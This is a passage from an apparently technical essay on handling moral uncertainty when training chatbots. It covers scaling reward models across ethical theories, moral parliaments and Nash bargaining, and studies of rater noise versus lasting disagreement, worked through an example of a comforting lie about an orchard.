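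MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way, and they don't think it reveals how theories truly compare. Two utilitarians might agree completely about humans, while only one thinks animals matter. If the theory that counts animals assigns five times as much value to a world with many animals, equalising the ranges cuts the value it assigns to humans to a fifth. It seems more natural to say that the two utilitarians agree about humans and that one thinks more is at stake.

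### Theories without numbers

All these methods rescale scores, so they require each theory to assign scores to its options. Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls the search for a common unit the "easy problem". The hard problem arises when a theory is merely ordinal, meaning that it ranks options without specifying how far apart they are. Its rankings cannot be averaged with another theory's scores.

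An ordinal theory also has trouble with estimation noise. Suppose the honesty theory only ranks options, with a touching poem above P and a clumsy one below P, level with M. The theory doesn't determine whether an even chance of the two poems is better than P, because it doesn't measure whether the possible gain is bigger than the possible loss.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a voting rule for ordinal theories, a form of the Borda count mentioned earlier. An option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it. If the poem is touching, N gets 2, P gets 0 and M gets −2. If it is clumsy, P gets 2, and N and M get −1 each. Averaging the two cases gives P a score of 1, N 0.5 and M −1.5. With the original numbers, the honesty theory favours N over P by 6 to 5. The count reverses this because it leaves out the size of the differences, a gain of 3 points for a touching poem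 and a loss of only 1 for a clumsy one.

Carr doubts that many credible theories are merely ordinal. A merely ordinal theory could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is any bigger than the first. Carr proposes using a range of scoring functions to model theories that give a rough idea of the size of such gaps but no exact numbers.

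In the orchard example, this might mean that k has no exact value but lies somewhere between ½ and 2. N and M both beat P for every k in that range, so P is ruled out. Neither N nor M beats the other across the whole range, so under a permissive rule the developer may send either. For a truly ordinal theory the range has no limits, and Carr acknowledges that the usable decision rules would then generally forbid an option only if some alternative is better under at least one theory and worse under none.

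In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes that the person deciding score an option under each theory by how much they would want the option if they supposed the theory to be true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. In an example close to the orchard case, someone wonders whether to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing, and gives some credence to an absolute ban on lying. The ban supplies no numbers, but the person can still imagine that it is correct and judge how much they would want to avoid the lie. All the scores then measure the strength of one person's desires, so they share a single unit.

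Some philosophers deny that desires under different suppositions are comparable. Makins replies that people make similar comparisons of belief without difficulty. For example, it makes sense to ask whether rain in London, supposing that it rains in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, supposing a positive test. The proposal also prevents a high-stakes theory with a tiny credence from automatically determining the decision, because a person's desires need not be as strong as the values the theory assigns.

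A drawback of this proposal is that k depends on the developer's desires. Two developers with the same evidence and the same credences could rank N and M differently because one of them cares more about honesty. Makins accepts this because the proposal concerns only the best means to a person's ends, and those ends can be open to moral criticism without being irrational. The desires may also include self-interest. A company that profits from pleasing its users could give M a high score even supposing that lying is wrong. The proposal leaves much of the original problem unsolved for a developer who wants to know what is right rather than what would best serve their own aims.

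### Noise under equal variance

So far, the theories' scores have been exact or had known probabilities. If the scores come from a reward model, estimation noise can change the unit of value itself.

Suppose a developer trains one reward model for each theory, with raters who judge as that theory requires, and takes the unit from a large set of answers. The true scores have a variance of 4 under both theories, so k should be 1. The welfare scores have almost no noise, but the honesty scores contain independent noise with a variance of 12, so their total variance is 4 + 12 = 16. The equal-variance method correctly divides the welfare scores by 2, but it divides the honesty scores by 4 instead of 2. Real differences under the honesty theory therefore count half as much as they should. Using this unit for the orchard replies amounts to setting k = ½, so M beats N by 6.25 to 5.75 when the two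 should tie.

If both sets of scores had the same proportion of noise, the errors would cancel. Otherwise, the theory whose scores are harder to estimate loses influence, regardless of its credibility or its stakes.

The developer can correct this by subtracting the noise variance before taking the square root, which gives √(16 − 12) = 2. This requires a good estimate of the noise. If the developer estimates the noise variance at 14 instead of 12, the divisor is √2, about 1.41, and the honesty theory counts 41% too much.

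Correcting the unit does not remove the noise from individual scores. If two answers differ by 8 points on the noisy honesty scale, the best estimate of their true difference, by the shrinkage formula given earlier, is 8 × 4/16 = 2 points, or one true standard deviation. Dividing the raw 8 points by the corrected unit of 2 would instead give four standard deviations. The developer therefore needs to shrink the scores before dividing them by 2.

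Taking the unit from the shrunken scores would also be a mistake. Their variance is only 1, so the divisor would be 1 and real differences would count double. Tarsney put a case to MacAskill and colleagues that shows how this can go wrong. It has three options, A, B and C, and two theories.

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2, if a certain fact holds | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
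| Theory 2, if it does not | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Averaged over the two possible states of the world, Theory 2's scores are 8, 10 and 12. Equalizing variance with Theory 1 stretches these to 0, 10 and 20, and C beats A by 11.1 to 8.9. The person then learns that the fact does not hold. Theory 2's scores are now 0, 10 and 20 without stretching, and the person's credence in it falls to 3/7. A now beats C by 11.4 to 8.6, even though the person has ruled out a state in which A was the best option.

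MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest setting the unit from the scores in each possible state, before averaging them. Theory 2 then needs no stretching, and A ranks first both before and after the news. The same approach gives the right unit for the noisy honesty scores. The shrunken scores have a variance of 1 and the remaining uncertainty about each true score has a variance of 3, for a total of 4.

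### Noise in comparisons

Inconsistent labels can affect the unit in the opposite direction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds that raters choose the better answer. Suppose two theories disagree about a pair of answers. Raters applying the first theory agree 95% of the time, and raters applying the second agree 70% of the time. The learned gaps are

log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.

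With equal credences, the first theory wins easily, as if it had about three and a half times as much at stake. But the second group may have been careless. If its members click at random in five of every nine comparisons and agree 95% of the time in the rest, their overall agreement is 4/9 × 95% + 5/9 × 50% = 70%. Once the random clicks are removed, the two theories have the same gap, so the choice should be a tie.

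To correct for this, the developer needs the rate of random clicks. Questions with one obvious answer can help estimate it, since these raters would get about 28% of them wrong. Fitting a model that allows for random clicks at the estimated rate raises the second gap from 0.85 back to 2.94.

The correction is harder when raters are attentive but the question is difficult. Raters can spot a lie in a reply more easily than they can judge what would comfort a dying man, so the welfare theory could have smaller learned gaps even if more is at stake under it. If difficulty shrinks all of that theory's gaps by the same factor, scaling both theories to equal variance cancels the effect, because the standard deviation shrinks by that factor too. Otherwise the developer needs outside information, such as a pair of answers known to differ by the same amount under both theories.

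How often raters prefer one option to another doesn't measure how much better it is, even if they choose with perfect care. In Carr's example, raters might prefer the $5,000 donation to the $4,999 one 99.9% of the time, and prefer it to bombing a school just as often. The reward gap would be 6.9 in both cases. To learn how much larger the second difference is, a developer would have to ask raters about gambles or ask directly how much better one option is than another. From the answers, the developer could work out the relative sizes of the differences within each theory, but would still need one of the methods above to find k.

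## How a moral parliament or a bargain treats each kind

The methods in the previous section are all meant to find k, the rate that converts points of honesty into points of welfare. A moral parliament doesn't require such a rate. In this decision rule, imaginary delegates represent moral theories in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in each, and they bargain or vote over what to do.

*Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (Bostrom, 2009) is an early sketch of the idea, which came out of joint work with Toby Ord. In Bostrom's example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the few they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but gives part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

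### Delegates and votes

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turn the sketch into a procedure, using a method called proportional chances voting.

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, a credence of 0.6 brings 60 delegates.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
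3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes.
5. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The imaginary lottery gives large groups a reason to bargain. Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. In a lottery, even a few votes for an option the majority hates would give it a chance of winning, so the majority does better by offering the minority a deal.

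Holding the lottery for real would be risky. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a hypothetical theory with a credence of 0.1% that favours a disastrous act, such as shutting down the internet forever. If a system held a real lottery in each of 1,000 conversations, with a 0.1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Of her delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, 30 also care about vertebrates but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. The pie suits the largest group, and the linguine is permissible according to 50 delegates, more than any other dish. But nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win after negotiation.

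In the orchard example, suppose the developer's credence in the welfare theory is 0.6. The 60 welfare delegates favour M, which they score 8, and the 40 honesty delegates favour N, which they score 6. Without a deal, the delegates expect a 60% chance of M and a 40% chance of N, which is worth 7.2 to the welfare side and 4.8 to the honesty side. Any other mix of M and N would make one side worse off, so the two sides make no deal and M wins by 60 votes to 40.

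A fourth reply could change that. Suppose the chatbot could suggest truthfully telling the father that the orchard is in good hands, without mentioning the sale. If this reply scores 7.5 for welfare and 5.5 for honesty, both sides prefer it to the lottery, and all 100 delegates can agree to vote for it.

### What the delegates believe about the facts

The honesty delegates score N at 6 only because they average over a touching poem and a clumsy one. Bostrom's sketch doesn't specify this averaging step. Newberry and Ord mention the expected value of a vote, but say little about what delegates should believe about non-moral facts.

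In the model in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), each theory ranks options by their expected score, averaged over the possible facts, before any bargaining starts. This assumes that every theory follows expected utility theory when the facts are uncertain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that some theories don't, and that they do not know how to adapt the model to include them.

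Lloyd gives every delegate the beliefs about the future that the decision-maker's evidence best supports. The delegates can then trade over uncertain events. In one of Lloyd's examples, there is a 20% chance that a second budget of 100 units will arrive later. One delegate has much more to lose than the other if that money goes to the wrong cause. This delegate spends its whole share of the first budget on the other's favourite cause, and in return gets control of about 75 units of the second budget if it arrives. If the second budget arrives, Lloyd recalculates the deal as if everyone had known it would, and the 75 units fall to about 55.

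Lloyd's delegates differ from the decision-maker only in that each is certain its own theory is true. This certainty would help with Heloise's box from the angel, described earlier. A delegate certain of Theory A can infer from the angel's promise that the box contains an azzip, and will want to open it. A delegate who still thought an azzip and a buzzip equally likely would vote to leave it shut.

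In these fuller models, doubt about the poem therefore enters each delegate's own calculation, and only doubt about values divides one delegate from another.

### The Nash bargaining rule

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with a rule from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. With two theories, the rule picks the option a with the highest value of

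(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁(a) is the first theory's expected score for the option, d₁ is its score for the fallback, and p₁ is the credence in that theory. The second theory has the same three quantities. An option that leaves either theory worse off than the fallback is not eligible.

Suppose P is the fallback and each theory has a credence of one half.

| Reply | Gain under the welfare theory | Gain under the honesty theory | Product |
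|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 3 | −1 | Not eligible |

The bargain selects N, even if lotteries are allowed. If the chatbot sends M with probability x and N otherwise, the gains are 1 + 2x and 1 − 2x, so the product is √(1 − 4x²), which is highest when x = 0.

Rescaling a theory doesn't change the result either. Multiplying every gain under the honesty theory by k multiplies every product by √k, so N still comes first. The expected-choiceworthiness rule ties N and M when k = 1 and picks M when k = ½. The pooled penalty with β = 1 picks P.

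The logarithm of the product shows why the rule treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It is

p₁ log(expected gain under theory 1) + p₂ log(expected gain under theory 2).

The average over the facts comes first, inside the logarithm, so it makes no difference how widely the poem's quality might vary. The average over the theories comes after the logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so a large gain under one theory only partly makes up for a small gain under the other.

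This asymmetry is reasonable. As long as both theories judge gambles by their average score, both rate the gamble on the poem above P, so a developer who sends P because the poem might be clumsy overrules every moral view they take seriously. Sending M instead of P would go against one of those views.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the asymmetry a fault. They describe James, a donor torn between a theory that favours charities for the poor and one that favours charities for animals. Under the Nash rule with suitable fallbacks, James should split the money in proportion to his credences, and many people find this split attractive. But the rule ranks it no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like the split would feel the same about the coin toss. In the orchard example, the rule treats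 N exactly like a reply that is certain to score 6.

If the theories are themselves risk-averse and rate N at 4.67, as in an earlier example, N is worse than P under both, so the bargain stays at P.

The rule also depends on accurate averages. N's gain is only 1 point under each theory, so if a reward model overrates N by more than that, the bargain may select a reply that should score below P under both theories. Each theory's scores therefore still need the shrinkage described earlier before bargaining begins.

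### Noise in the seats

An ensemble looks somewhat like a parliament because its members score the same replies and often disagree, so a developer might give each member a seat. Suppose each theory has two reward models, and one of each pair rates the poem as touching while the other rates it as clumsy. The four delegates have equal weight, and P is the fallback.

| Gain over P | Welfare, touching | Welfare, clumsy | Honesty, touching | Honesty, clumsy |
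|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| M | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The two rows contain the same four numbers, so the bargain no longer distinguishes N from M. The last delegate loses from either reply, and therefore from any lottery that includes one, so the bargain falls back to P, which is also the choice under the pooled penalty.

N now has two objectors that it should not have. Each has the same values as another delegate and disagrees only about whether this poem is any good. In a vote, the delegate in the last column would give P a quarter of the support, even though both theories rank N above P on average over the poem's possible quality.

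Larger ensembles can make the problem worse. Suppose nine of the ten reward models for each theory score the poem 7 and one scores it 4. The mean is 6.7, well above P, but the single low scorer can still block N. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a low scorer, which could make the bargain more cautious.

The members of an ensemble trained on pooled votes can also fail to capture the moral split over M. In that case no delegate objects strongly to M, even though it is wrong according to one of the theories, while N may still face objections that come only from chance in training.

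To avoid these errors, the developer needs separate scores for each theory and must average each theory's scores across its reward models before the bargaining starts. The two delegates' gains are then 1 and 1 for N, and 3 and −1 for M. Ordinary comparisons don't record which theory a rater was applying, so the developer must get that information another way.

### Theories that vote inside a learning agent

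In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran experiments in which moral theories voted on an agent's actions. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only the people the agent harms.

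In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, a separate neural network for each theory casts some of that theory's votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The networks learn by competing with each other. The method is named after Nash's concept of equilibrium among competitors and is different from the bargaining rule described above.

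In the basic dilemma, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Saving votes had no benefit, so each theory spent all of its votes on its preferred action. In another experiment, each episode contained two dilemmas, and the stakes of the second were hidden during the vote on the first. The theories then saved votes when the stakes of the first were low, and the result began to depend on the number of people on the track.

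A second dilemma offered a possible compromise.

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley. The option favoured under the theory with the higher credence won instead. The Nash bargaining rule can do better. Suppose there are six people on the track, the credences are equal, and the fallback is each theory's worst score. Diverting the trolley then gives gains of 4 and 3 for the two theories, while pushing gives 5 and 0 and doing nothing gives 0 and 4, so the bargain selects diversion.

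Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, doesn't allow tactical voting. Each theory's vote is its expected score for the action, scaled by the equal-variance method from the previous section. Variance voting did choose the compromise when the credences were close. But in many cases, adding a doomsday button that neither theory would ever press changed its choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The same button made no difference to Nash voting.

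In variance voting, each theory estimates the average total score that would follow from an action if the compromise policy made all later decisions. Each theory therefore averages over the possible facts before it votes, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model. The experiments do not show how well this works when a theory's scores are hard to learn, because the researchers specified all the scores themselves. They also used only one training run for each variant, and some runs were unstable.

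Philosophers have since cited the experiments. Lloyd mentions them alongside voting-based theories of moral uncertainty, and as an example of expected choiceworthiness with rescaled scores.

### Choosing the fallback

The bargain selected N because P was the fallback, but a developer could have chosen a different fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including each theory's worst available score, a lottery between the theories' top-ranked options, and doing nothing. The table applies some of these to the orchard example, assuming equal credences and allowing lotteries. The forged deed from the previous section scores 6 for welfare and 0 for honesty.

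| Fallback | Fallback's welfare and honesty scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 and 5 | N |
| Worst score under each theory among P, N and M | 5 and 4 | N 75%, M 25% |
| The same, with the forged deed available | 5 and 0 | M |
| Worst score under each theory among N and M | 6 and 4 | N 50%, M 50% |
| Even lottery between N and M, the theories' favourites | 7 and 5 | N 50%, M 50% |
| M | 8 and 4 | M |

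The forged deed changes the result although no delegate wants it. It lowers the honesty theory's worst score to 0, so M's score of 4 now looks like a large gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option dominates. This excludes the deed, which is worse than M under both theories, and P, which is worse than N under both. The fallback scores are then 6 and 4 with or without the deed.

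The last row matters for chatbots because, if the fallback is the reference model's behaviour and that model already lies to be kind, the welfare delegates have no reason to agree to anything else.

A fallback can also give a lot of power to a theory that the developer barely believes. With P as the fallback and a credence p of at least one half in the welfare theory, the best lottery sends M with probability p − ½. Even when p is 0.99, the chatbot sends M only 49% of the time, and without lotteries it never does. If the developer has any nonzero credence in the honesty theory, that theory can block any option it ranks below P, however much is at stake for the welfare theory.

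The table gives little reason to consider N the bargain's only correct answer. In every row, though, the result depends on N's average and not on its variance. If the poem were equally likely to score 16 or −4, its mean would still be 6, and all six results would stay the same as long as the fallback scores did.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more principled fallback. They imagine that each theory owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. If bargaining produces no agreement, the decision-maker spends each share as its theory recommends. A donor torn between two charities therefore splits the money by default.

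The bargain departs from that split only if the result is better according to both theories. Suppose one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors funding contraception. If half the budget goes to each, the effects cancel out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so the bargain is to spend all the money on those.

When the options can't be divided, each theory gets lottery tickets instead of money. In one example, a flooded mine has trapped 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker is torn between Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

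| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, saving some of each | 16 | 8 |

With equal credences, the lottery between the first two options is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both views, so a bargain between them selects it. If the numbers are taken at face value, the expected-choiceworthiness rule would instead save the canaries, which scores 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither shaft.

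In the orchard example, no deal improves on the lottery between N and M for both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider letting the lottery stand, but disagree among themselves about whether that is plausible. Their alternative is to pick the option most likely to win the lottery, and to permit any option that ties for first. Under this rule, the developer may send either N or M when the credences are equal, but must send M if the credence in the welfare theory rises to 0.51. The size of each theory's preference matters only if a trade between the theories is possible.

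### One decision or many

Bargaining over each conversation separately can leave every theory worse off than bargaining over them together. Suppose only P and M are available for the father's question. In another conversation, the only choices are a plain reply that scores 5 under both theories and a blunt reply that scores 4 for welfare and 8 for honesty. If the plain reply is the fallback in each conversation, M is rejected because it scores below the fallback for honesty, and the blunt reply is rejected because it scores below the fallback for welfare.

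If the delegates bargain over both conversations together, they can agree to send M in the first and the blunt reply in the second. Each theory loses 1 point in one conversation and gains 3 in the other, so both end up 2 points ahead. If the scores are on a common scale, the expected-choiceworthiness rule would recommend the same two replies whether applied to the conversations together or separately.

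Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian theory, under which the second choice matters much more, and a common-sense theory, under which the first does. If she bargains over the choices separately, with the worst outcomes as the fallback, she should toss a fair coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it.

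Newberry and Ord acknowledge a similar problem with voting. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a parliament that compares two options at a time never settles on one. Considering all of a person's choices at once would solve this, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

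Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the bargain cover whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, so she should, but she can't plan the rest of her life in one sitting. A chatbot's developer trains a policy that will answer many people, so by the same reasoning the delegates should bargain over the policy as a whole.

This can be done without listing every possible policy. The policy could be trained to maximise p₁ log G₁ + p₂ log G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are its average gains over the fallback under the two theories. Once both gains are positive, a small improvement under the first theory counts in proportion to p₁/G₁, and one under the second in proportion to p₂/G₂. A theory therefore gets more weight when the policy's gain under it is small. The fallback policy would still determine much of the outcome.

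In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, partly because of the small-worlds problem. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the pair are more neutral in the version published in 2024, where they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Counting the theories

Philosophers keep dividing moral theories into finer variants, and a good rule shouldn't change its answer just because of a new distinction. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, 90 utilitarian delegates have the same number of votes whether they form one party or ten parties of nine. The exponents in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula have the same effect. If a theory with a credence of 0.5 splits into two identical halves, its gain g enters the product as g^0.25 × g^0.25, which equals the original g^0.5.

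Other designs can fail this test. Ecoffet and Lehman consider a scheme in which a theory's budget equals its credence and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the votes are 0.77 and 0.63, and utilitarianism wins. If deontology splits into two variants with credences of 0.2 each, their votes total 0.89, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

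Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the Nash rule without exponents, so credence affects the result only through the fallback. Splitting a theory into variants can change the result under such a rule if each variant counts separately. With fallback scores of 5 and 4, the best lottery in the orchard example sends M 25% of the time. If the honesty theory counts as two identical delegates, each with full weight, this falls to zero.

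A rule that passes the test for identical copies still gives no protection when an ensemble's members take the seats, because the members are not identical. One welfare delegate gains 3 points from N and the other loses 1, and the exponents cannot merge them into a single delegate with a gain of 1. Before giving two reward models separate seats, a developer should ask whether they would still disagree if both were given the poem's outcome. The two welfare models would then agree, so they should share a delegate. A welfare model and an honesty model would still disagree about M, so they can hold separate seats.

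## Whether preference data can tell noise from lasting disagreement

Before giving the welfare theory and the honesty theory separate delegates, a developer has to find out which disagreements among raters will last. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the developer can't learn this from any amount of ordinary preference data, and they work out which additional questions to raters would help.

### Three panels with the same vote

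Suppose 1,000 people compare M, the kind lie about the orchard, with P, the plain and truthful reply, and 500 choose each. Very different panels could produce this vote:

- Everyone wavers. Each rater picks M half the time and might well answer differently tomorrow.
- There are two firm camps. Half the raters always pick M and half always pick P.
- Nobody has a preference. The raters find the replies equally good, or can't compare them, and pick at random because the form demands a choice.

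Three quantities describe a panel. The raters' average leaning, μ, runs from −1 (always P) to +1 (always M). The variance of their leanings, τ, measures persistent disagreement. The third quantity, α, is the share of answers for which the rater has no preference to report. All three panels have μ = 0, but τ is 1 for the firm camps and 0 for the other two, and α is 1 only for the panel without preferences.

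If raters with no preference choose by tossing a fair coin, M's expected share of the vote is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so the votes determine only μ. For a given μ, every combination of α and τ is possible as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits follow from how far one rater can lean. If a rater has no preference a fraction a of the time, their leaning is at most 1 − a in either direction, so its square is also at most 1 − a. Averaging over all raters gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α. If all the raters are alike, τ is 0. If each rater always picks M, always picks P or never has a preference, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two kinds of panel produces every value in between.

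A lopsided vote narrows the range of possible values for τ, but the range is still wide. If 80% of the votes go to M, μ is 0.6 and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.64. It is 0 if each rater picks M 80% of the time, and 0.64 if 80% of raters always pick M and the rest never do.

More votes don't help, because panels with the same μ are equally likely to produce any given set of votes. A statistical test that mistakes a wavering panel for two camps 10% of the time will therefore detect two real camps only 10% of the time, and miss them the other 90%. Any such test is wrong at least half the time on at least one of the two panels.

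### Asking the same person again

The remedy for the first ambiguity is to ask some raters the same question twice. Code a choice of M as +1 and a choice of P as −1. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is

(1 − average product)/2.

For two raters picked at random, the answers are independent and the average product is μ². For two answers from one rater with leaning m, the average product is m². Averaged over all raters, m² is μ² + τ, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. The two disagreement rates are therefore

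between different raters: (1 − μ²)/2,

between one rater's two answers: (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other leaves τ/2, half the persistent variance.

| Panel | Two raters disagree | One rater's two answers disagree | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 1 |
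| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two camps that each follow their view 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |

The total variance of a single vote is 1 − μ², which is twice the disagreement rate between different raters. In the last row the total is 1, so 36% of the variance is persistent. This split is another use of the law of total variance, with the rater in place of the moral theory.

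The method assumes that a rater's leaning stays fixed and that the two answers are otherwise independent. The panel will look more firmly divided than it is if raters remember their first answers and repeat them, and less firmly divided if they really change their minds between sessions. Repeated questions also will not expose the misunderstanding if a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out.

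### Letting raters decline to choose

Repeated answers can't distinguish a wavering panel from one with no preferences, since τ is 0 for both. To measure α, the developer can let raters decline to choose and count how many do. This option alone doesn't measure τ, because neither the wavering raters nor the two firm camps would use it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the developer needs both repeated answers and the option to decline to determine all three quantities.

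A single "no preference" button covers both raters who find the replies equally good and raters who can't compare them. Separate buttons would show the share of raters in each group. If the developer also repeats the question with these buttons, the answers show whether the same people decline to choose each time and whether their preferences differ from other raters' when they do choose.

If raters can't say they have no preference, even μ can be wrong. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference between two answers and always pick the longer one, while the other 60% split evenly. The longer answer gets 70% of the votes (40% + 30%), although the raters who have a preference favour neither answer overall. Randomising the order of the answers corrects for a bias towards the first one, but not for a bias towards the longer one.

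Opinion surveys have the same problem. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the distribution of responses changes greatly when surveys add an "I don't know" option.

### Denoise, personalise or ask

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates of α and τ into a decision rule with a threshold for each:

1. If α is above its threshold, ask the raters for more information or hold off acting on the comparison.
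2. If α is low but τ is above its threshold, personalise, so that different users can get different answers.
3. If both are low, denoise, which means treating the disagreement as error and averaging it out.

The authors put the check on α first because they consider it safer to ask again than to average or personalise answers that may not be preferences at all. If raters split into two firm camps over M and P, the developer would personalise, so users who share the welfare raters' outlook would get the kind lie. That may satisfy both groups of users, but the developer would still not know whether telling the lie is right.

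Applying the rule to a single comparison takes a lot of data. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable probability of getting any action wrong. For each comparison, it is enough to have

- (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) ordinary votes,
- (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
- (2/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) answers with the option to decline.

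For one comparison with Γ = 0.13 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 36,000 votes, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the option to decline. Measuring α takes much less data because the developer can count it directly, whereas τ is the difference between two estimates.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and much smaller samples can be useful. The average product of n repeated pairs has a standard error of at most 1/√n, or 0.05 for 400 pairs. Collecting 400 pairs for one comparison is still a lot, but a developer could spread them over 400 comparisons and also collect answers from different raters on each. The gap between the two disagreement rates would then give the average τ for the whole dataset, but not the τ for any particular comparison.

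To test the rule, Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 comparisons, 120 for each action, and set both thresholds at 0.15. The right action was to denoise when τ and α were both 0.02, to personalise when τ was 0.35, and to ask about the comparison when α was 0.35. All three groups had the same values of μ, so ordinary votes gave no information about the right action.

Each comparison had 512 ordinary votes and between 2 and 64 answers of each additional kind. With ordinary votes alone, the best strategy was to give the same recommendation every time, which is right for a third of comparisons. Adding repeated answers identified the comparisons to personalise but did not separate those to ask about from those to denoise. Adding the option to decline identified the comparisons to ask about but did not separate those to personalise from those to denoise. Only combining the two reliably recovered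 all three actions. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test confirms the mathematics but does not show how real people answer.

### Repeated decisions about kidneys

In two studies, a group of researchers asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The earlier paper, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), reports two experiments with ten sessions each over two weeks. Every session had 60 cases, six of which were repeated in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the repeated cases harder to recognise.

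The researchers recruited 30 people for the first experiment and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that matched that person's more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. In the second experiment, average stability was at least 99% for the three easy cases and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six cases the same way every time they saw them.

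Mistaken clicks explain little of this. In the second experiment, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change their choice in fewer than 2% of trials.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger group. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 cases, including six that appeared twice in every session. In the easiest of the six, seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each patient. Participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and were most consistent on the easiest cases.

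These inconsistencies also make people's choices harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's answers. It was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both fluctuated than for people who were consistent in both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person might reverse the next day.

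### One case worked through

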